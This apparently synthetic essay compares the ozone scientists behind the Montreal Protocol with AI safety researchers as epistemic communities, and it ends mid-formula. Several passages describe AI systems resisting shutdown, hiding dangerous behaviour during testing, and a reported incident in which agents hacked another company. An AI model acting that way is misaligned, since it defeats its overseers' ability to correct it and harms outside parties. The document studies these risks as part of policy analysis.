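# Ozone scientists and AI safety researchers compared as expert networks

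## What an expert network is and how it can change what governments want

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of validity and a policy aim. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the term its standard definition in 1992. One of his main cases was a small group of atmospheric scientists and officials who pressed governments in the 1970s and 1980s to control chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These stable industrial gases, once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is among the great successes of international cooperation, though Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, thinks scholars still do not understand it well. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm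 and how to prevent it, face the similar task of persuading governments to act on a danger before most of the damage has happened.

Governments accepted the costs of protecting the ozone layer when its loss was still largely a prediction. When the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, it acted on a hypothesis and on computer models of future ozone loss. Nobody yet had data on any actual change in the atmosphere, as Grundmann points out in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. Even in the early 1980s, the usual forecast was a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a hundred years, while the costs would come much sooner. In 1987 an expert team assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the price of replacement chemicals at three to five times that of CFCs, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization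 of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. The governments' decisions are hard to explain with theories that treat each state as a shrewd judge of its own advantage, because ministers could not work out that advantage for themselves. Haas argues that experts helped them do so.

### What separates an epistemic community from a lobby

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, starts from professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. Four things hold them together:

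- shared values, which give members a reason to act in public at all;
- shared causal beliefs, meaning beliefs about what produces a harm and so about which action would prevent it;
- shared notions of validity, the criteria that members themselves set for weighing and accepting evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at a problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

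Many groups meet one or two of these conditions, so Haas uses a grid to sort them by whether their members share causal beliefs and whether they share principled beliefs (his term for values).

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Members do not share principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

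A companion grid instead classifies groups by whether their members have a consensual knowledge base and common interests. Epistemic communities again have both. Haas uses economists as an example. As a whole they form a profession, with shared methods but no common cause. Keynesians, who work on particular projects that follow from their own view of the economy, could form an epistemic community within that profession. Government departments differ from both because, according to Haas, they act largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

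Haas distinguishes experts from lobbyists, who also argue for policies and cite evidence, by how they respond to findings that undermine their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. His example comes from a study of whaling in the same special issue. The study distinguishes cetologists (scientists who study whales) from whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. If new surveys had found a whale stock to be much healthier than anyone thought, cetologists who had asked for limits because the stock was collapsing would have had to stop asking, but campaigners who objected to killing whales at all would have had no reason to stop.

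This test is demanding and hard to run. It requires a real anomaly to appear, and it assumes that a policy depends on one causal claim. Grundmann interviewed an American ozone scientist who had for some time argued against human causes of the Antarctic ozone hole but still favoured precaution, comparing it to buying fire insurance. Someone who reasons this way can lose confidence in the causal claim and keep supporting controls without being a lobbyist in any ordinary sense.

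Few scholars apply the definition strictly. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted some 638 works that cited Haas's article and found that authors rarely identified a community by its four shared elements. More often they used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. We therefore learn little about AI safety researchers just from calling them an epistemic community.

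### How experts change a state's interest

A state's interest here means what its government believes it would gain or lose from a policy. That belief can change even if the government's underlying wishes do not. A health ministry that believes CFCs are inert would see only drawbacks in a ban. The same ministry, just as concerned for its citizens' health, would see the ban quite differently if it believed what Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland told the press in 1974, that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. According to Haas, experts may tell decision-makers directly what their interest is, or explain the problem and leave them to deduce it. A government that has changed its mind may then put pressure on other governments, so a network with good access to a few capitals could affect many.

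Haas describes the process through three dynamics: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Haas means uncertainty about how a physical or social process works and what will follow from acting on it. He does not mean guesses about a rival government's intentions, for which politicians have their own rules of thumb. Leaders often notice how little they understand only after a shock, such as the discovery of the ozone hole. In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists took more than two years to explain it. But uncertainty does not always favour the experts. Haas notes that politicians also use it to justify waiting, and CFC producers asked them to wait. Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric scientist, replied at a US congressional hearing that if the models could be wrong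 by a factor of two, the problem might be half as big as they indicated or twice as big.

Ministers need more than raw data to decide what to do, so experts then have to explain the causes and consequences. It helps a great deal if they give a single account. An atmospheric scientist told Gibson (2015) that by 1980 at least six or seven separate reviews of ozone science had appeared in about two years, from bodies such as NASA, the US National Academy of Sciences and the British government. Industry and others paid more attention to the reviews' differences than to what they had in common. He therefore worked with colleagues abroad towards a single international scientific assessment, a report in which many experts jointly tell governments what they know, what remains uncertain and how confident they are. This made it harder for people to pick whichever review they liked best, even though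 the science itself had not changed.

The last step is institutionalisation, in which experts gain posts and procedures that keep their advice reaching governments after the initial alarm has passed. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), organised four panels to advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. According to Andersen and colleagues, the panels accepted only qualified experts, published their findings without political censorship, and guided governments' decisions on how fast to tighten the controls and which substances to add. Tolba also let industry and military experts onto the technology panel, preferring those from organisations that had pledged to give up ozone-depleting chemicals.

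Experts can influence governments in this way even if they are wrong. Haas says explicitly that an epistemic community supplies consensual knowledge, which is not necessarily true, and that he is studying its political influence. He also thinks that how far states follow a network's preferences still depends on how power is distributed among them.

### The ozone network

UCLouvain's teaching chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, which follows Haas, lists the community's members by institution. The scientists are Rowland and Molina at the University of California, Irvine; Cicerone at Michigan; Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy at Harvard; Richard Stolarski and Robert Watson at NASA; Paul Crutzen at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany; and Joseph Farman at the British Antarctic Survey. The officials are Tolba and Peter Usher at UNEP, EPA head Lee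 Thomas and some unnamed EPA staff, and John Negroponte and Richard Benedick at the US State Department.

Haas names fourteen people as members of the network, ten of them at American institutions and none at a company that made CFCs. Two of the fourteen, Thomas and Benedick, helped make US policy, so the network was partly persuading its own members. By including them, Haas assumes some of the influence he sets out to explain.

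Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the phase-out of these chemicals, provide a detailed chronology. The main dates are these:

- 1974: Molina and Rowland publish the hypothesis, in *Nature*, that CFCs migrate to the stratosphere and deplete ozone. With the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, they hold a press conference and call for a boycott and ban of CFC aerosols.
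- 1978: US agencies ban non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products, after consumer boycotts and after most American companies have already switched. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden pass bans too. The rest of Europe carries on.
- 1985: In March thirty-four countries agree on the Vienna Convention, which commits them to cooperate on research and observation and mentions CFCs only in an annex. The report of the ozone hole comes two months later.
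- 1987: On 16 September twenty-four nations and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol. Its first controls, which Andersen and colleagues call meagre, cover CFCs and halons (gases used mainly against fire).
- 1990: In London the parties agree to phase CFCs out altogether, bring further chemicals under control and create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

Scholars dispute how much of this the experts caused. Haas makes the strongest claim for them in a second article, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than thirty-five interviews. He argues that the network affected the timing and severity of the rules and, by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed the setting in which everyone else decided. Grundmann rejects any single cause, whether a chemical firm's search for profit or the consensus of an epistemic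 community, and gives much of the credit to a few scientists who campaigned openly and to the drama of the ozone hole. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, treats the technological power of companies as central. Hickmann (2014), in *Science-Policy Interaction in International Environmental Politics*, argues that influence ran the other way, with national interests shaping how scientists produced and interpreted key ozone findings. Karen Litfin, whose book on the case is reviewed in India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, argues that the contest between bodies of knowledge mattered more than the experts themselves. Even the order of events is disputed, since Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, denies that scientific consensus came first and motivated the policy. Several of these accounts could be partly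 true together. But because they disagree about how much the ozone network mattered, another network's close resemblance to it would be weaker evidence of future influence than Haas's account alone would imply.

### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

The ozone network formed around one hypothesis about one family of gases. AI safety researchers have no single hypothesis or object of study in common, but they all study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and what would prevent it. They work in companies, universities, non-profits and government. The harms they study include loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. This definition includes a government scientist who runs evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do) for dangerous abilities. It excludes an engineer who only raises a model's average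 accuracy, even if she worries about these harms, because it depends on the work a person does.

Other writers define the group differently, and its size depends heavily on whose definition is used. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies Haas's concept to a very broad population of researchers, engineers, graduate students, staff of non-profit organisations, campaigners and some technology workers in general. Belfield found strong shared causal beliefs and common policy projects among them. His evidence includes an open letter on autonomous weapons signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, and a protest by 3,000 Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. However, signing such a letter shows that people share a value, and is much weaker evidence that they agree on how a harm comes about. Much of this population belongs with the social movements on Haas's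 grid. Belfield also uses a second framework, worker bargaining, to explain the population's successes.

A much narrower definition would count only people who work on alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under the worst conditions. It defines AI safety as the broad effort to prevent and limit harms across a system's whole life, including through company procedures and government standards. People who study severe harm from advanced AI fall between the two, because they include governance specialists, whom the narrow definition leaves out, but not everyone who works on the everyday failures of ordinary software.

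AI ethics is a neighbouring field with a strong interest in harms such as discrimination. Experts who took part in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described the safety and ethics communities as having aligned goals but different methods, and blamed the distance between them on access to people and knowledge. Some also felt that IASEAI, a conference meant to bring both together, still leaned towards safety because the safety groups had more money and presence. Even if they are right about the goals, the two fields may not count as one network under Haas's third criterion, because people who use different methods may not accept the same things as evidence.

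AI safety is also a young field. In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described it as an emerging community that had no independent conference, met at workshops within the large machine-learning conferences, and still faced debate over when, and whether, its concerns would come true.

Haas's withdrawal test is harder to apply to AI safety than it was to ozone. Scientists who expected CFCs to thin the ozone layer could in principle have measured the layer for long enough and found it intact. AI safety researchers, as Navaie explains, have to gather evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent, and an advanced model might hide such behaviour during testing, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. The worry is reasonable, but it leaves an outsider unsure what result would lead these experts to withdraw their advice.

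### Why some networks should have more influence than others

Belfield lists conditions under which epistemic communities persuade, taken from Cross, another scholar of such groups. The issue should be uncertain and politically salient. The experts should have access to decision-makers and get involved early, or while the matter is still technical. Respected quantitative data should exist, and the experts should seem more credible and more cohesive than their competitors. Together with Haas's account, these conditions suggest five points on which to compare the ozone network with AI safety researchers: agreement on the cause of harm, measurement of the danger, employment and funding, posts in government, and internal divisions.

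Agreement on the cause matters most directly, because the experts' advice depends on it. Ozone scientists could name the gases responsible, so a government that believed them knew what to restrict. Experts who agree that a technology is dangerous but disagree about the cause will recommend different things, and a minister can reasonably wait for them to agree before acting.

Governments have to take less on trust when experts can measure a problem. Rowland told the *New York Times* in December 1986 that the ozone loss over Antarctica had turned a computer hypothesis into "a current reality and cause for concern". Until then, industry could object that regulators wanted to act on pure theory. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose AI system, so AI safety researchers may find it hard to produce a measurement as clear as the Antarctic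 one.

Who pays experts affects whether people believe them and whether they can say what they think. Haas warns that a shared faith in scientific method does not make scientists immune to pressure from their employers. But he adds that atmospheric scientists at one company stood by their findings even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. CFC manufacturers also paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories, so the ozone network did not develop free of industry money. Some AI safety researchers work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and so assess their own employers' products. The danger is capture, in which a regulated industry comes to steer the experts or officials who should judge it.

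Experts have placement when they hold government or treaty posts from which they can shape decisions. An adviser without such a post has to persuade someone new each time the minister changes. Haas expects a network's influence to last to the extent that it consolidates power inside national administrations and international secretariats. Tolba's position at UNEP shows how much one well-placed member can arrange.

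Experts who accept the same causal story can still be divided over priorities, tactics or whom to work with, and outsiders do not always distinguish these divisions from disagreement about causes. Haas observes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue. Dunlop gives an example from her research on growth hormones in farming. Expert communities in the European Union and the United States read the same evidence differently, and policy-makers on each side could cite experts in support of the policy they had chosen.

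## Agreement on what causes the harm

Ozone scientists could write down their main causal belief in three lines of chemistry. Once a CFC has drifted up into the stratosphere, the ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a chlorine atom from the molecule. For CFC-11, one of the commonest of these gases:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom reacts with ozone (O₃) to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight produces at these heights:

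Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and free the chlorine atom. It can repeat the cycle many thousands of times before it ends up in a compound that does not attack ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. A few parts of chlorine per billion parts of air can therefore deplete ozone, which is thousands of times more plentiful.

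Scientists could check each part of this account separately. Chemists measured how fast the reactions happened in laboratories, and instruments on balloons found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere in the 1970s. The size of the effect was much harder to determine because it depended on many other simultaneous reactions.

### Three explanations of the Antarctic hole

The cycle above could not explain the ozone hole. It works best about 40 kilometres up, where single oxygen atoms are plentiful. The worst of the Antarctic loss was between 15 and 20 kilometres, according to Watson, Albritton and colleagues in the report of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review that NASA and four other bodies set up in October 1986. Single oxygen atoms are scarce at that height in the polar spring. By 1986 scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation for the hole.

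Some meteorologists thought the ozone hole came from air movement rather than chemical destruction. They suggested that the sun, returning after the polar night, warmed the air and made it rise, bringing up ozone-poor air from below. Other scientists blamed the solar cycle. The sun had been very active around 1980, and strong solar radiation creates nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which could have sunk over the pole and destroyed ozone there. Under either explanation, CFCs had little to do with the hole, and under the solar one, it would close by itself as the sun became less active.

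The chlorine explanation needed two additions to the older chemistry. Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and her colleagues proposed that the thin ice clouds of the Antarctic winter convert harmless chlorine compounds into a reactive form:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone. Mario Molina and Luisa Molina then showed how the chlorine could be released again without free oxygen atoms. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide can combine, and sunlight breaks the pair into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule.

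These explanations implied different things about what else instruments should find in the air.

| Explanation | What the air in the hole should contain | What scientists measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rising air | More nitrous oxide and other gases from below | Less nitrous oxide, a sign that the air had sunk |
| Solar cycle | Plenty of nitrogen oxides | Very little |
| Chlorine and ice clouds | A great deal of chlorine monoxide and little nitrogen oxide | Both |

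Ground measurements in Antarctica in 1986 already favoured chlorine as the cause. The most persuasive evidence came from an expedition that NASA led from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, in August and September 1987. One of its two aircraft was an ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, which could fly through the damaged ozone layer. It carried one instrument that measured ozone and another, built by James Anderson's group at Harvard, that measured chlorine monoxide.

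In late August the chlorine monoxide reading rose sharply as the plane crossed into the polar vortex, the ring of winds that seals off the Antarctic air in winter, but ozone was still about the same on both sides of the boundary. By mid-September chlorine monoxide inside the vortex was at least a hundred times its normal level, and ozone there had fallen by more than half. Even on a small scale, ozone dipped wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The chlorine monoxide had appeared before the ozone fell, and when scientists put the measured amounts into the reactions, they could account for most of the loss. Both findings made it less likely that some other difference across the boundary explained the correlation.

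The best-known of these measurements come from the flight of 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so nobody at the signing could have relied on them. In 1988, Watson and colleagues published the panel's judgement that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the loss. They also judged the weather essential, because the unusual chemistry could happen only in the isolated, very cold air of the vortex.

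### Was the agreement only visible afterwards?

Ozone scientists were less confident about the cause of the hole in 1987 than they later became. A scientist could accept that CFCs released chlorine and that chlorine destroyed ozone, and still doubt that this had made the hole. The cause of the worldwide ozone decline was even less settled. In 1988 Watson and colleagues said only that the observed losses in the northern hemisphere "may be due wholly, or in part" to gases such as CFCs. The solar cycle, which had failed to explain the hole, turned out to account for a significant share of the worldwide decline that satellites had recorded since the late 1970s.

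So the objection is partly right. Governments signed because of a mechanism that works high in the stratosphere, while a different one, still in dispute, was doing the visible damage much lower down. The chemists argued over pathways and amounts, but they suspected the same substances, and every version of the chlorine account implied the same policy, which was to make less of them. Even the scientist who told Grundmann he had doubted that humans caused the hole wanted controls as insurance.

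The fair question about AI safety researchers is therefore whether they share a suspected cause and a remedy despite their disagreements, not whether they agree as fully as ozone scientists did by 1990.

### How AI could cause severe harm

There are at least three accounts of how advanced AI could do severe harm. Each describes a chain of steps that must all happen for the harm to occur.

Misuse starts with a person who wants to cause mass harm, for instance with an engineered virus. A model gives them help they could not easily have found elsewhere, either because the developer's safeguards fail or because they run a copy that has none. The person then manages to make and spread the virus, and public defences fail to contain it. Few experts doubt that people will try to misuse AI, but there is disagreement about how much a model adds to what a determined person could learn anyway, and about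 whether a shortage of skill and materials would still stop them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 73 per cent said that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The chain for loss of control through misaligned goals is longer:

1. Developers build systems that outperform people at most of the work that matters.
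2. These systems act as agents, which means that they pursue goals over many steps with little supervision.
3. Training gives them goals that differ from what their developers intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the worry as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".
4. They seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.
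5. People notice too late, or cannot correct or stop the systems.

A small survey shows where along this chain experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

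| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

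The groups are quite close on whether advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, which sounds like the most speculative of the four claims. They are furthest apart on whether people could switch such a system off. If that is right, much of the dispute is about whether people and institutions could still step in once something had gone wrong.

However, safety researchers made up only 9.3 per cent of the sample, probably seven people, since their averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge to which Field also belonged.

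Field sees two clusters of belief in the answers, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters group statements that tend to go together, and he included correlations as low as 0.25, so they don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. He also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the theory. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. He suggests that better explanation would help. It might, but people who find an argument unconvincing also tend not to read more about it.

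In the account of gradual loss of influence, people lose control without any machine rebelling. Companies and governments hand tasks to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and competitors who hold back lose ground. Firms, armies and ministries stop depending on human workers and human judgement. Eventually people can no longer take the decisions back, even though nobody decided to give them up. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit organisation concerned with such risks, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy and society, "we are handing over more and more power to it". Experts differ over whether voters and governments would notice and reverse the process. They also differ over how much of it would count as a loss, since a country that gives up some control by letting machines run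 its power grid may be glad to have done so.

The target for controls is much less obvious with AI than it was with CFCs. Someone worried about misuse will look first at who can access a model. A researcher who fears misaligned goals will want to change how companies train and test models, and may not trust even a responsible owner with one. In the gradual account, much of the cause is competition between organisations, which would remain a problem even if every model did exactly what its owner asked.

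### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise common to these chains. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control throughout.

Their argument starts with speed. Inventing a method, building a useful product on it, and getting that product widely used are separate steps, and each takes time. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools slowly for good reasons, including legal ones. They conclude that even if a model's test scores rise quickly, its effects on the world will arrive slowly enough for people to learn from the failures.

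They then question what superhuman intelligence would achieve. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which depends on tools, money and permission as well as intelligence. They doubt that AI would greatly outperform skilled people with good software at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, since chance and human stubbornness limit everyone. Giving a system the right goals is also only one way to control it. Engineers already limit what programs can access, monitor and audit them, and build in ways to shut them down. A business that wants to rely on an AI system will first try it on small tasks, and won't give it larger ones if it misinterprets its instructions.

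This leads them to a different policy, which they call resilience. They would put most defences against misuse downstream, in email filters, software security and the screening of orders for dangerous biological material, because nobody can tell from a request for a persuasive email whether it is for marketing or fraud. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, since that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

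People who fear loss of control reply that the slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks offers little protection if the most dangerous use is inside the companies that build it. AI systems there already help to develop their successors, and no outside customer has to adopt anything. They also argue that gradually increasing trust in a system works only if good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones, and a system that could recognise a test might behave well until it had real power. They add that some organisations do not wait for proof of reliability when their rivals are moving faster.

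Both sides can cite an incident from the summer of 2026, when, as the Los Angeles Times reports, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem. Someone who accepts the misaligned-goals account would see several links of the chain at once, because the agents had a goal, acted together, and went beyond their limits. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it was a security failure with ordinary remedies, that people discovered it and have learned from it, and that the damage was moderate. The incident weakens the idea that companies will tightly restrict untrustworthy agents. It doesn't show whether people would recover as easily from a failure by much more capable systems, which is the main point in dispute.

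### What the surveys asked, and when

Surveys of AI experts seem to contradict each other. In one, only 3 per cent of researchers are most worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe). In others, the typical researcher puts the chance of such an outcome at 5 or 10 per cent.

The 3 per cent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study that analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. The higher figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Grace and colleagues ran its 2023 survey. AI Impacts released its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business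 publication Portfolio, gives its main results. In February 2026, the organisers of a closed summit on existential risk also polled the AI safety leaders and thinkers who attended.

| Who answered | Fieldwork | Number | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
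| Authors of AI papers, mostly in universities | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI academics, engineers and a few safety researchers | Between mid-2024 and early 2025 | 111 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Authors at six leading AI venues | December 2024 | 1,580 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
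| AI safety leaders at a summit | February 2026 | 59 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

Differences between the questions explain much of the contradiction. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance this century, but is certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election, could honestly name misinformation as the main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to write down one thing, and the answers varied so widely that even the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6 per cent, while jobs reached 7.1 per cent. Compared with those figures, 3.4 per cent is low but not negligible. The researchers coded "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 per cent, and "disempowerment" at 1.0 per cent. Because an answer could have more than one code, the three together account for at most about 8 per cent of answers.

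O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The spread of worries partly supports that reading. But 51 per cent of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed, which fits the reading less well, though the survey did not define AGI.

Asking for a probability of extinction puts the idea into the respondent's head. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round of Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers for this reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the questions dwelt on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.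 Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

Van Erven's complaint does not apply to every version of the question, because one did specify a mechanism. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and others for the chance that human inability to control AI would do so. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so the narrower question should get lower answers. But 51 per cent of those who saw it gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw the broad question. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it suggests that respondents were not adding up the probabilities of the separate ways AI could cause the catastrophe.

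Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that even average answers are not an accurate guide. They also cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

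An average also hides how much the answers vary. As Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, so a minister could hardly treat the median of 10 per cent as a shared finding. Most respondents did want more safety research, though, and Hanania goes too far when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

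The results also depend on who replies. In the University College London survey, 7.6 per cent of the people invited started the questionnaire, and only about 4 per cent were included in the analysis. The response rate for AI Impacts was 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, who now publish less at the conferences from which the sample was drawn. The summit's guests had largely chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high, so their median of 25 per cent is a measure of how worried AI safety leaders are and very little evidence of how worried other experts should be. The guests also did not all mean the same thing by their answers. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that such a future need not be bad.

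Almost all of these answers predate the AI systems of 2026, and every survey in the table predates the incidents of that summer. By September some specialists were speaking much more urgently. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Both had long worried about the problem, and their individual views can't show whether opinion in the wider field has changed.

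The only later poll of researchers is small. The technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the results. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Yet most respondents thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI and from its effects on society. So even after the summer's incidents, there is little sign that AI researchers are converging on one mechanism.

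### Agreeing that a risk deserves work

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement mentions no mechanism, so, like the earlier letter on autonomous weapons, it shows that the signatories share a priority but not how they think the harm would happen.

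The surveys show the same pattern. In 2023, 70 per cent of the respondents to Grace and colleagues wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and Portfolio reports 72 per cent for 2024. Support was weaker on a narrower question. When Grace and colleagues presented Russell's argument about misaligned goals, 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both.

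AI safety leaders are more worried about AI than other AI researchers are, but they too disagree about how it would cause harm. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted their community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, the field's classic concern. We shouldn't make too much of this, because the organisers asked about changes to current spending, and a respondent might think a large programme important but already well funded. The summit's reading list also included popular papers on human takeover, which may have influenced the answers. Even so, these experts disagreed about where additional researchers and money should go, and those who expected AGI later were the most willing to move effort away from misaligned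 AI.

Haas's theory requires experts to share more than alarm. In December 2024 AI researchers were evenly split on the basic question of speed, with 34 per cent saying that faster global progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent saying slower and 29 per cent preferring the current pace. Atmospheric chemists in 1987 are very unlikely to have split evenly over whether the world should make more CFCs or fewer.

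Some measures would help under several accounts of the harm. Strong security around a model's underlying files makes it harder for criminals to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Reports of serious incidents would be useful to everyone. But the accounts conflict on some of the largest choices. Keeping powerful models in the hands of a few closely supervised companies looks prudent to someone who fears engineered viruses or runaway agents, but someone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize power could see it as a step towards that catastrophe.

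## How well the danger can be measured

Ozone scientists who disagreed about the cause of the loss could still agree on how much ozone there was. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so an instrument on the ground can work out how much of the gas lies overhead from the sunlight that gets through. The Oxford physicist Gordon Dobson built the standard instrument in the 1920s. It compares two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Leaving out the scattering of light by air and dust, which operators correct for, the calculation is:

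Ω = [ln(I₁⁰/I₂⁰) − ln(I₁/I₂)] / [(α₁ − α₂) × μ]

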